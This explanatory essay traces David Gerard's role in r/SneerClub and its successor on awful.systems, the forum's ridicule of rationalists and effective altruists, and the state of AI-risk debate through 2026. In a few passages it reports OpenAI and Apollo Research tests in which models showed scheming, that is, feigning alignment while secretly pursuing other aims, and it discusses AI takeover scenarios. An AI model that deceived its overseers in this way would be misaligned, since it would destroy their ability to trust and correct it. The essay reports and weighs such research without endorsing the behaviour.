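# David Gerard, r/SneerClub and the mockery of rationalists and AI doomers

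## What was r/SneerClub, and what was David Gerard's part in it?

r/SneerClub was a forum on Reddit for ridiculing the rationalist community, effective altruism, and writing about the danger that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. It opened in 2015 or 2016, and since 2023 a successor has run on awful.systems, an independent discussion site. Members called what they did sneering: mocking a person or an idea before a sympathetic audience, without trying to persuade the target. David Gerard, an Australian systems administrator and writer, was one of the forum's moderators and one of its best-known participants. Outside these circles people know him mostly for two books against cryptocurrency, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), and for two decades as a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia. Before he mocked the rationalists he had spent several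 years as a regular on their main website.

The rationalists are a loose community interested in reasoning, cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement), and the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded their main forum, LessWrong, in 2009. He had at first wanted to speed up the arrival of a superhuman AI, but came to think that a carelessly designed one could destroy humanity. Much early writing on that risk appeared on LessWrong. Yudkowsky's very long fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), brought the site many readers. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. His readership overlaps heavily with LessWrong's.

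Effective altruism is a related movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its members prioritize existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and they rank AI high among such risks. "AI doomer" is a usually mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity.

The forum covered more than AI. In *Not the critic who counts*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that it targeted basically anyone who wrote anything nice about nerds or Silicon Valley, or who had ties to the rationalists, effective altruism, futurism or AI risk. He named Alexander, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson among its regular victims.

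### The name and the sidebar

SneerClub grew out of r/badphilosophy, a subreddit (a single forum within Reddit) for laughing at bad philosophical argument. Yudkowsky and LessWrong came up often there and in similar forums, and some of the material had little to do with philosophy, so a few contributors created a separate subreddit for it. The exact year is unclear. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* gives the year as 2016, but it also quotes a joke in the subreddit's sidebar about "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015", which may count the earlier mockery in r/badphilosophy.

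The name came from Yudkowsky. Members of Dark Lord Potter, a forum for Harry Potter fan fiction, had come to dislike HPMOR, and Yudkowsky wrote a comment to explain why. He began by describing the "Sneer Club", which he called a standard internet phenomenon, whose members enjoy "getting together and picking on designated targets". He expected such clubs to attract people high in the Dark Triad, psychologists' collective name for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In his account, members keep coming back because the others congratulate them when they land what feels like a good hit.

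Yudkowsky thought it made no difference whether the target deserved the sneering. His example was a club for sneering at religious people: he agreed with its members that God does not exist, but still expected the club to fill up with bullies. He also expected such clubs to spread to new targets. His best guess was that contributors to RationalWiki, a sceptical, progressive wiki with a mocking style, had started with homeopathy, decided that mocking it was very funny, and gone on to subjects like the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He thought members of Dark Lord Potter were also reacting to wounded status. They considered their forum the most elite of its kind, and then an outsider's story won praise from published authors. He attributed RationalWiki's hostility to LessWrong to the same cause, saying that talking about probability theory had replaced talking about science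 as what made someone look snooty.

This explanation has a believable mechanism, group reward, but no evidence. Yudkowsky more or less acknowledged that himself by writing "I generalize", "I expect", "I suspect" and "I infer" throughout the text. A bigger problem is that the explanation fits any hostile group equally well, including one whose criticisms are right. A LessWrong member made a version of this complaint in *Typical Sneer Fallacy*, about a different quarrel over HPMOR. A pseudonymous reviewer with a physics background had attacked the novel's science, and Yudkowsky called the criticisms fake. Several physicists then told him that the reviewer was right on a point about energy conservation and quantum mechanics. The LessWrong member, also a physicist, defined the fallacy as ignoring genuine criticism because one has mistaken it for pure sneer.

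SneerClub's founders adopted the label and put Yudkowsky's comment in the sidebar, where a subreddit normally keeps its description and rules. They don't seem to have explained why, but outsiders often read it as a confession. In *A really simplistic experiment for LessWrong*, a discussion thread on that site, one commenter argued that people who fitted Yudkowsky's description had decided it sounded cool and adopted it as their own. In *Small-Scale Question Sunday for November 20, 2022*, a user of The Motte, a debating site with roots among Slate Star Codex readers, similarly thought that the members did not use the name ironically and were comfortable being what Yudkowsky said they were.

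A SneerClub moderator in the LessWrong thread said that the sidebar quoted Yudkowsky sarcastically. This is the only account from inside the forum, and it is probably right. The forum habitually mocked rationalist prose, and a diagnosis of psychopathy prompted by an argument over fan fiction was well suited to that. In *it's out! Embrace The Void podcast* (2021), a thread about a regular's podcast appearance, a member wrote that SneerClub "is not, and never has been, a serious place". Still, sarcasm in the sidebar does not change much for the person being mocked. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread doubted that bullying and sarcastic bullying look very different to the target.

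### Gerard on LessWrong and RationalWiki

Gerard did much of his writing on RationalWiki, the main example in Yudkowsky's comment. Sceptics founded the site in 2007 in response to Conservapedia, a conservative Christian rival to Wikipedia. Gerard joined about a year later and made more than 30,000 edits.

*Reliable Sources* (2024), by TracingWoodgrains, is the fullest account of Gerard's years among the rationalists, and it is hostile. TracingWoodgrains set out to show how Gerard had used Wikipedia against people he disliked. TracingWoodgrains has many friends among rationalists and effective altruists, disclaims neutrality in the opening note, and casts Gerard as the rationalists' "vindictive ex". Gerard declined to comment. The article's quotations from Gerard are much better evidence than its explanations of his behaviour. He nearly always posted under his own name and rarely asked anyone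 to delete anything, so readers can look up the quoted comments.

Before Gerard ever posted on LessWrong, he wrote an early RationalWiki article about it. He wrote that most of the site's articles were very interesting and that Yudkowsky was smart, but that there was a "personality cult" around him. Gerard joined the site in October 2010 at a friend's urging. He introduced himself by writing, "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me. Or productive, anyway." Over the next few years he posted more than three thousand comments, which even TracingWoodgrains calls mostly earnest and free of snark. Gerard said that he came for the "really smart people" and that the site was less weird than he had expected. He also found that LessWrong's users rewarded criticism when he phrased it well.

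For a while Gerard acted as a go-between for RationalWiki and LessWrong. He told RationalWiki's readers that LessWrong was their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". He told LessWrong's readers that RationalWiki mucked out the toxic swamps of human belief while they worked on raising the general level of sanity, and that the teasing was affectionate. But Yudkowsky gave him detailed criticism of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, and remarked that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen". The two were still talking civilly through much of 2013, and Yudkowsky said that Gerard, though often critical, was not a troll.

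Some of Gerard's complaints were long-standing. He disliked the jargon, and he agreed with Alexander that newcomers met a flood of posts that made no sense unless they already accepted a particular view of superhuman AI. He objected to the LessWrong slogan "politics is the mind-killer", which means that political loyalty wrecks people's reasoning, because he thought it protected a background libertarianism from challenge. The occasional threads on race and IQ repelled him.

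Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010. It concerns a future superintelligence with benevolent aims. The sooner such a machine exists, the more good it can do, so it has a reason to want people in its past to hurry. It cannot act on the past directly, but it could adopt a policy of punishing everyone who knew that it might one day exist and did not help to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Anyone who foresees that policy has a reason to start helping now. The thought experiment is named after the mythical beast that kills whoever looks at it, because people who have never heard the argument are safe. The argument has an obvious gap, since punishing anybody gains the machine nothing once it exists. It works only under an unusual theory of rational choice in which an agent carries out such threats anyway, and some people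 on LessWrong took such theories seriously.

Yudkowsky deleted the post, which helped make it famous. TracingWoodgrains says the basilisk was a passing curiosity for most users, but Gerard called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that every history of the site would include it. He then did much to make that happen, working on RationalWiki's article about it hundreds of times from early 2013. David Auerbach's article in *Slate* brought the story to a general audience in July 2014.

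By then Gerard was fed up with LessWrong. In mid-2013 he was commiserating with another user about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site, and by early 2014 he found "quite a lot of LW utterly offputting and repellent". That year he also worked steadily on RationalWiki's article on neoreaction, the anti-democratic online movement associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin, and in April he created one on effective altruism. He had begun to connect LessWrong with the neoreactionaries, though the overlap in membership was small. In one survey, fewer than 2% of the site's users gave neoreaction as their politics. Yudkowsky detested the movement, and Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of it. Gerard objected to the tone of Alexander's blog, which he thought was too patient with neoreactionaries even while refuting them.

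TracingWoodgrains attributes the change to disappointments elsewhere, mainly a bruising fight on Wikipedia in 2013, and to Gerard's distress at seeing a far right grow in the online culture he had helped build. These may be part of the explanation, but Gerard made the remark about a personality cult before his first LessWrong comment, and he objected to the politics even in his friendly years. Judging by the quotes, he seems to have been a critic from the start who gradually stopped finding the good parts worth the bad ones. When SneerClub opened a year or two later, he had already collected material and practiced using it on a wiki.

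### The moderator

Gerard's work as a moderator is the worst-documented part of the story. Reddit's moderators are volunteers who write a forum's rules, remove posts, ban users and pin announcements, and normally only they can see the log of those actions. Published accounts do not give the date Gerard became a moderator. TracingWoodgrains, who counted thousands of his edits on other sites, lists SneerClub among the subreddits where he commented but never mentions him moderating it. The other moderators used pseudonyms, and the archived threads omit commenters' names. None of this material links a particular rule, ban or pinned post to Gerard.

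One moderator's intervention is recorded in the LessWrong thread about the sidebar. The thread's author had posted the same question on both forums, asking what each side would tell the other to bridge the "worldview gap". A SneerClub moderator shut down the SneerClub thread, in keeping with the forum's rule that it was not a debate club. The moderator who then appeared on LessWrong called the people there "obscenely delusional". Nothing identifies this moderator as Gerard, and SneerClub had several moderators.

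His standing among the regulars is easier to see. In the 2021 podcast thread, the regular who had been on the show apologised for not finding time to mention "my esteemed friend David Gerard" and joked about the two of them going on Joe Rogan's programme together.

### The move to awful.systems

In June 2023, moderators made thousands of Reddit forums private, as Mathew Ingram (2023) reported in *Reddit goes to war with its volunteer moderators*. They were protesting new terms for Reddit's API, the interface through which outside software reads and posts to the site. SneerClub's community on awful.systems and Gerard's account there both date from that year. Judging by the dates, the protest is the most likely cause of the move. The new site runs on Lemmy, free software that lets independently owned forums exchange posts, so its moderators don't answer to a company. It also holds an archive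 of the old subreddit's threads.

The subreddit survived. By 2026 the sidebar on awful.systems linked to "our twin at Reddit", and members copied posts between the two. Gerard moved one across himself early that year because, he said, Reddit objected to links to Yarvin's newsletter.

Gerard posts often on awful.systems, mostly about the AI industry. His profile listed twenty posts from about 4 to 18 September 2025. Fifteen went to TechTakes, a sister community for mocking the technology business, and all of these linked to his own news site, Pivot to AI. The other five went to SneerClub. They included *New Scientist*'s unfavourable review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of AI, a *New Humanist* article headed "The rationalist murders", and a spoof website for a "Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers".

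By late 2026 Gerard's profile listed him as a moderator of the site's community for mocking cryptocurrency, but his position in SneerClub was unclear from it. The two subjects overlap. When asked there in 2026 why many rationalists like cryptocurrency, he answered that both "come from the same Californian Ideology roots", a reference to a 1990s essay on Silicon Valley's blend of counterculture and free-market politics.

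The successor is small and steady, with about 970 readers in autumn 2024 and about 1,250 in spring 2026. Its 25 latest threads at that point went back roughly four months, and Gerard had started at least three of them, including the newest. Most of the threads had between 10 and 40 votes, and two had 131. Members are somewhat more active than the thread count suggests, because they post their shorter jibes in a weekly thread on TechTakes for "sneers not worth an entire post".

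## How did the forum ridicule rationalist, effective altruist and AI-risk writing?

Most SneerClub threads started with something a rationalist had written or said. A member posted a link or pasted a passage, gave it a rude or deadpan title, and often added a line of comment. Other members voted on the post and replied. They rarely explained who anybody was, because the regulars already knew.

Posters often put most of the joke in the title. An April 2025 thread about rationalists' claims to predict the future was titled "Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn". Gerard titled a September 2025 post "shocked, shocked at all these racists", a reference to a line in *Casablanca*.

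A typical post, from about August 2024, mocked a YouTube interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, about how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. Bostrom suggested that a company could tell its model, in its standing instructions, that it had woken up in a great mood. The poster gave the timestamp, quoted the passage, and joked that if chatbots are conscious, telling them to be happy "will absolutely work". Bostrom had said that the instruction might do nothing, and that at best it made a positive experience slightly more likely. The joke depended on ignoring these hedges, which were in the quotation just above it. The poster also listed Bostrom's other suggestions, putting the idea of archiving old models, so that people could compensate them later, next to keeping "pinky swears". This makes archiving sound silly without giving a reason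 to reject it.

Other posts had less substance. One member quoted a news report on a psychiatric study, which found that people taking high doses of prescription amphetamines had five times the risk of a first psychosis or mania. The quoted passage had nothing to do with LessWrong, but the member's only comment was that the finding might explain some of what goes on there.

The replies mixed jokes, digressions and corrections. In a thread about a satirical essay on venture capitalists who want to be intellectuals, the poster quoted some passages and wrote "Masterful." One reader objected that French town centres are not as immaculate as the essay claimed, but called the sneer "otherwise perfect". Others discussed French skin care. Somebody called the investor Paul Graham "just not smart", citing his devotion to Lisp, an old programming language that hackers had supposedly abandoned almost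 half a century ago. A former Lisp programmer replied that the few people who still use it do interesting things with it. Another, who had also worked in Lisp professionally, thought it overrated because newer languages had copied most of its good ideas. Neither defended Graham.

Regulars also used nicknames, such as "Big Yud" for Yudkowsky. The successor's sidebar includes the phrase "hurling ordure at the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL that plays on treacle, a syrup. Critics of the AI industry coined TESCREAL to stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The acronym reflects a serious but disputed claim that these movements have a common ancestry. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will transform human beings and carry them into space, and longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh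 heavily in present decisions.

A few posts contained hardly any jokes. In spring 2026 a member tried to work out who really owned Lighthaven, a rationalist events venue in Berkeley, by comparing tax filings with a court complaint about a $20 million loan. The member called the result a hypothesis.

### Jokes from the archive

Newcomers regularly asked what the forum was for, and the answers included several of its standard jokes. In one thread, probably from 2017 or 2018, a former psychology student recommended Yudkowsky's debates with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci to anyone who wanted to see a man "clearly out of his element". Another member then pasted part of a transcript about mind uploading, the idea that a person could live on in a computer copy of their brain.

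Pigliucci objected that uploading kills the original person. Yudkowsky agreed that if his old body went on thinking after the copy was made, there would be two continuations of him, and killing either would be murder. But he thought that if doctors stopped all activity in his brain under anaesthetic, copied it, and never restarted the old body, he would continue in only one place. Pigliucci asked why halting the old body was not itself murder. The member called all this "Olympic level gymnastics".

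The phrase is funny, but it doesn't identify which step of the argument fails. Yudkowsky was relying on a view, defended by respected philosophers, that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's mental life and not of a particular body. On that view the order of events matters, because a brain that stops before it is copied never has experiences that the copy lacks. Someone who thinks a person is a living body will side with Pigliucci. The member quoted enough for readers to judge for themselves, but clearly expected them to need no explanation.

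In spring 2026, a member went through an essay on a similar subject that Alexander had published on April Fools' Day 2018. In the essay, consciousness is a mathematical object, so two identical copies of a mind share a single stream of experience. An AI could therefore "capture" someone by running a million simulated copies and then altering them slightly, which would leave 99.9999% of the person inside the simulation. The member called this "a kind of nuts I hadn't happened upon before", but also made the useful point that Roko's basilisk needs an assumption of this sort, since a threat to torture a copy is much less frightening if the copy is somebody else. The member also suggested that Alexander chose the date for plausible deniability, which is less fair because it lets a critic hold him to the essay whether he meant it or not.

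The thread with the Pigliucci transcript also contains the forum's best parody of Slate Star Codex. A member described a typical essay there as "obviously X is true", followed by a thousand words leading to a reactionary conclusion. The member said that the reasoning was usually sound and often well sourced, but that X might be false, true only out of context, or too complicated for a yes or no. The member, a progressive, first noticed the pattern when X was a claim that some races are smarter than others, and guessed that the forum's Marxists first noticed it when X was praise of capitalism.

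This is a real criticism, and readers can check it against any essay by asking what the essay assumes at the start. But the member named no particular essay, so the thread doesn't show how common the fault was. The member was also fairly sympathetic to rationalism, and found it useful to catalogue cognitive biases and to think in degrees of confidence, but complained that Slate Star Codex was bad at this.

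Some jokes were about the forum itself. In a thread apparently from early 2022, someone who had found SneerClub by searching for "effective altruism" asked what it was. Somebody answered, "We are jocks who beat up nerds." Another member explained that the joke mocked rationalists' complaints of being nerds bullied by jocks, as well as their habit of sorting people into two camps and always considering their own the better one. This member added that most people on the forum were nerds themselves. A computer scientist said that much of their own disgust came from what Yudkowsky and others had done to their field.

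The newcomer suggested that a clearer sidebar would save people from asking. When somebody else agreed that it might also attract more members, a regular asked whether they were trying to "grow the movement", and another answered, "Eight lives saved per post made." Effective altruists talk about growing their movement and compare charities by the cost of saving a life. The joke applies both habits to a forum for insults. Most outsiders, including the newcomer, would not have understood it.

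### The argument about AI risk

The same thread turned serious when a member offered advice on charity. The member said that organisations trying to do the most measurable good per dollar were probably decent, but that anyone funding think tanks to imagine existential risks was "probably in charlatan land". A reader who was considering a career in AI or animal welfare asked why and got a long answer, although Aaronson has complained that the forum never discusses AI itself.

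The member first argued that nobody can properly quantify an existential risk, that it is often unclear what would reduce one, and that rationalists give figures that feel right to them. This matters especially for utilitarians, who choose between causes by multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability. With eight billion people alive, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If the true figure is one in a billion, it saves eight, and if the project accidentally speeds up a dangerous technology, it causes deaths. When nobody can tell which case is true, the multiplication doesn't help much.

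The member then doubted several steps in the usual story of an AI takeover:

- Intelligence may be a set of trade-offs, a point borrowed from the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski, and not a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing.
- An AI might be unable to improve itself over and over.
- Even a much cleverer machine might lose to human numbers and logistics, or fail to get the workers and materials it needed.
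- It might have complicated motives, and no wish to turn the world into paperclips (the stock example of an AI pursuing a trivial goal to the end).

The member also warned that some remedies could be worse than the risks they were meant to prevent. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones so that the police could stop anyone developing a technology capable of destroying civilisation. The member thought such a system would favour totalitarian rulers. When the reader asked whether Bostrom wanted this, the member softened the charge, saying that Bostrom seemed to consider it the least bad option. The member advised working on known problems and leaving the rest to science fiction writers.

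Another participant replied that doubting an AI catastrophe was reasonable but missed the point. Nobody will know whether intelligence is a set of trade-offs, or what an AI's motives would be, unless someone studies these questions, and the participant saw this as a reason to pay experts to do so. This seems right as far as it goes, since ignorance of a risk doesn't make it small, and the sceptic had half conceded it by saying that rationalists had as little evidence as the sceptic did, "or even less". The participant's example was less helpful to their case. They said many rationalists had supported OpenAI for this reason until it became "basically Microsoft-owned", which illustrates fairly well how hard it is to know whether money spent on AI safety will make anyone safer.

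The forum did not try to persuade its targets, but it could be quite persuasive to a bystander. The reader found the sceptic more convincing. They still thought AI deserved some research, but now called the subject overblown and wondered about working on something else. The sceptic pointed out that data science is useful in ecology and global health, and the reader left with a revised plan.

In 2023 a machine-learning engineer who had broken with LessWrong asked the new SneerClub on awful.systems to predict whether AI would reach average human level in a quarter of human "domains" before 2030. The engineer also asked whether robots that build robots would bring on a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology. Many members rejected the first question because nobody can count the domains of human ability. Others answered it. One said the world was no closer to a general AI than 20 years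 earlier, and another called GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "just a step above Mad Libs in terms of intelligence". A third called the chance of rapid, runaway self-improvement "basically nil" and pointed out that chip supplies had still not recovered from the disruptions of previous years.

A chemist gave the best answer to the engineer, who had proposed that robots could test a million molecules against a disease. The chemist replied that laboratories already test tens of thousands automatically, but the machines mostly move liquid between tubes and take a simple measurement. People still have to make pure compounds, design a meaningful experiment, choose the right protein to target, and improve a promising molecule until it reaches that protein without damaging the patient's liver. Simulating all this gets expensive very quickly and can produce precise scores that are entirely wrong.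 By this argument, even a very capable AI could not remove every delay by thinking faster.

The quality of the forum's arguments was uneven. In a September 2025 thread, a long comment by stingpie (2025) argued that a superintelligent paperclip-maker would stay on good terms with humanity, because people could rebuild it if something destroyed it. That holds only while the machine needs people, and the usual fear is about what happens afterwards. The comment also ruled out superintelligence this century, arguing that simulating a single brain in real time would take 800 petaflops (800 million billion calculations a second) and 800 terabytes of memory. But El Capitan, the supercomputer it used for comparison, has about twice that speed and six times that memory. The remaining obstacle it gave was moving data between chips, but its calculation squares the number of chips and treats the result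 as a data rate.

A regular objected to the whole approach, arguing that an AI might not need to copy a brain, since steam engines outperformed elephants without copying muscles. The regular was still sceptical because artificial neurons seem much less effective than real ones, even those of a bee or a roundworm. Intelligence might be more like being a fish than like travelling underwater, which submarines do well.

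### Gerard on AI doom

Gerard's own comments were shorter. In the 2023 thread, where he was marked as a moderator, he told the engineer that the singularity was "the S in TESCREAL" and that anyone who needed more of an answer had more deprogramming to do. He joked that venture capitalists who spread fear about AI were worried that an old model, GPT-3, could already write better tweets than they did. He explained that the moderators had held off for a while to avoid being unkind to "recovering rationalists", but the engineer soon got a 24-hour ban.

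By 2025 he was making the case mostly by posting news. He titled his post of the *New Scientist* review "New Scientist reviews the Yudkowsky/Soares book. They don't recommend it." The reviewer complained that the book had essentially nothing on climate change and compared its reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. The comparison fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he thinks disaster is likely and isn't arguing from a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

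OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, published on 17 September 2025, described tests for "scheming", which it defined as an AI pretending to be aligned (to share its developers' aims) while secretly pursuing something else. It reported behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models during controlled tests, made with the evaluation company Apollo Research, and described an early method of reducing it. The next day Gerard published an article on his news site headlined "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". OpenAI was reporting on existing models, and a controlled test is the sensible place to look for such behaviour first, though the headline is defensible if "scheming AI" means a machine with a lasting secret plan out in the world.

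In *Pivot to AI*, Gerard usually writes about present failures and harms. The podcast's tagline, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", is a joke about people who blame the user whenever a chatbot fails. In March 2026 he devoted an episode to chatbots in warfare, with the summary "what if Anthropic and OpenAI were both bad". A person can worry about both chatbots choosing targets and human extinction, so harms like these bear on priorities without making extinction any less likely.

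### The evidence from 2026

Sneerers fairly complained that forecasters graded their own predictions too generously. In *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*, a member recalled that the cartoonist Scott Adams took credit for predicting Donald Trump's first victory, although he had predicted a landslide and Trump lost the popular vote. The member suspected that rationalists did the same. The sneerers' own forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, and those about AI capabilities have held up poorly.

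METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks a model can complete. In early 2026, *AI 157 Burn the Boats* reported a score of 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, had predicted a few months earlier that models would reach 24 hours only at the end of the year. According to the newsletter, progress had already made this forecast look too slow. The newsletter also noted that METR called its measurement "extremely noisy" because the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. The plausible range was 6 to 98 hours, though even a 6-hour task is far more demanding than Mad Libs.

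The runaway self-improvement that members doubted is still only a forecast. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reported that the AI Futures Project, which publishes predictions about AI, expects a system able to match an AI company's employee in 2027. Such a system could then work on making itself smarter. The rapid gains on software tasks make a system like this easier to believe in than it was in 2023, but they don't show that self-improvement would follow.

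The scheming tests count against the broader idea that misbehaving AI is just science fiction, but they are weak evidence of how often AI would misbehave outside a controlled test.

None of this settles whether AI will cause human extinction. That would require a system to cause harm on a vast scale, people to fail to stop it, and the system to have some way of acting on the physical world. The chemist's delays and the shortage of chips are relevant to the last condition, and tests of software skill provide little information about either.

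The complaint about invented probabilities has held up best. Wennerberg quoted two recent estimates from people who work on AI safety. Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. These are different events over different periods, and both figures are personal judgements, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. The member who called the chance of runaway self-improvement "basically nil" had no calculation behind that estimate either.

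## How did David Gerard justify sneering instead of debating?

Gerard doesn't seem to have written a full defence of sneering. When TracingWoodgrains asked him for comment in 2024, he replied that he couldn't see it "as any sort of productive use of my time". His reasons have to be gathered from remarks he made for other purposes to Wikipedia editors, to readers of his old website about Scientology, and on his blog. The rule against debate was r/SneerClub's, and the best testimony in its favour came from an anonymous commenter on someone else's blog.

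### Advocates and non-advocates

Gerard came closest to stating a principle during a Wikipedia dispute over a list of prominent effective altruists. He wanted the list to keep highlighting someone involved in a minor scandal, and he asked for help on Wikipedia's fringe theories noticeboard. Other editors pointed out his history of mocking effective altruists elsewhere. He answered that advocating a cluster of fringe movements "is not symmetrical with not being an advocate", and that fringe advocates always try to present the two as symmetrical.

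The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who promote a fringe movement have an interest in making it look respectable.
2. People who don't promote it have no matching interest, and simply hold the ordinary view.
3. Rationalism and effective altruism are fringe movements.
4. So their critics don't owe them the treatment they would owe an equal opponent.

Gerard made this argument in response to a charge of bias. Applying it to sneering requires the further assumption that only equal opponents have a claim to a debate. That assumption has some merit, because an odd claim takes a minute to make but may take an afternoon to refute, and nobody is obliged to spend that time.

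But the second premise doesn't describe Gerard very well. He worked on an article about Roko's basilisk hundreds of times, which is more than declining to advocate it. Wikipedia's editors eventually took a similar view of his work on Scott Alexander. They voted to bar him from editing articles about Alexander after he had boasted of sending the *New York Times* a great deal of material for its 2021 article on Alexander's blog. Even if all three premises are true, they only justify ignoring the rationalists, and a critic would need some further reason to mock them for years.

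Gerard's evidence for the third premise was also poor. He told the noticeboard that effective altruism belonged there because it kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an incredibly valuable form of charity. Effective altruists do fund work on AI risk, but the basilisk has very little to do with it.

### Is AI risk still a fringe concern?

On Wikipedia, Gerard usually judged whether something mattered by looking for it in what the site calls reliable sources, mostly established newspapers and academic publications. If it hadn't appeared there, he wrote, "the real world didn't care". AI risk now easily passes this test. In his LessWrong days, Gerard had thought it absurd to call newspapers reliable, and said that anyone ever quoted in one would laugh in horror.

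On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its speed (statement reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

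Fortune (2026) reported that politicians from both parties responded immediately after Jacob Coxon's warning about an AI apocalypse went viral that September, with the Republican senator Ted Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell". Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the chance of extinction appears above, publicly backed Coxon and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

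None of this makes extinction a consensus forecast, since people can want the means to slow AI down without expecting it to kill them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. They thought such forecasts overestimated existing technology and underestimated the complexity of the real world. So "fringe" may still be a fair word for Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, but it no longer describes the general worry about AI, and the asymmetry argument works only if it does.

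Expert support had not impressed forum members in 2023 either. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, a thread on the old subreddit, one participant pointed out that some signatories were respected researchers with no connection to AI safety. Somebody replied that a physics professor's support wouldn't make perpetual motion any more believable. Someone later argued that a forecast of doom also depends on cybersecurity, robotics and industrial production, which an AI researcher may know very little about.

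That is a good reason to want evidence as well as signatures. But it is hard to combine with Gerard's argument, which relies on mainstream opinion to determine who is fringe. A critic who discounts experts when they start to worry has to argue about the substance instead.

### Doom as marketing

Gerard did answer the executives. In *Crypto collapse?* (Castor and Gerard, 2023), he and the journalist Amy Castor argued that talk of doom helps AI companies sell their products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might endanger humanity and that the government should license large providers. Around the same time, he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if he disliked the regulations there. Castor and Gerard concluded that Altman wanted "a pile of money and a regulatory moat around his business", meaning rules that would keep smaller competitors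 out. They suggested that if he believed his warnings about AI, it would be sensible to shut OpenAI down.

They also thought that talk of AI doom was a distraction. One of their examples was the National Eating Disorders Association, which replaced its hotline staff with a chatbot four days after they unionised. The chatbot then gave callers harmful advice. Meanwhile the press excitedly covered an Air Force drone that had supposedly killed its operator in a simulation. A colonel had described a thought experiment as if it were a test.

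Castor and Gerard conceded that it was "not impossible" for AI to take over the world, but they thought the technology was nowhere near doing so because ChatGPT was only a "stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". This assessment has held up poorly, since models were completing long software tasks by early 2026. The claim about incentives doesn't depend on it and should be judged separately.

The idea of a corporate PR stunt does not explain where the fear of AI came from, and Castor and Gerard half admitted this by calling Yudkowsky "completely sincere". David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that the idea was "demonstrably false", since the concerns go back decades and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. Members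 of the forum disagreed. In the 2023 thread, one compared AI safety to oil companies' greenwashing. Another thought it was mostly a coincidence that doom had gone mainstream as venture capital dried up, and attributed its spread to ChatGPT, which had made AI impressive to ordinary people.

A weaker version is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that doomers had given AI companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that chatbots would soon change the world. But a warning can be both profitable and correct, so even this version gives little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

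The marketing theory doesn't explain the 2026 letter well, because companies don't usually advertise a product by asking for help to slow it down. The regulatory moat theory explains it better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as one in which no lab could risk slowing down alone. A slowdown that bound every lab would solve that, and might also protect whichever lab was ahead when it began.

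### Social hygiene

Long before LessWrong existed, Gerard ran a website attacking the Church of Scientology. He called dealing with Scientology "part of basic social hygiene" and compared it to cleaning the toilet regularly. He said that Scientology itself wasn't important, but the organisation "must be made an example of" to stop others interfering with the internet.

As a defence of sneering, this would mean that some groups harm the communities around them, that somebody has to keep cleaning up the damage, and that whoever does so doesn't need to win an argument with those groups. The rationalists would be one such group, though Gerard does not appear to have applied the phrase to them himself. He did describe them in the language of cults, as in his remarks about "deprogramming" and Yudkowsky's "personality cult".

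The comparison explains why sneering needn't persuade its target, since making an example of somebody is meant to affect everybody else. For example, a teenager who finds the basilisk funny before finding it frightening may be better off.

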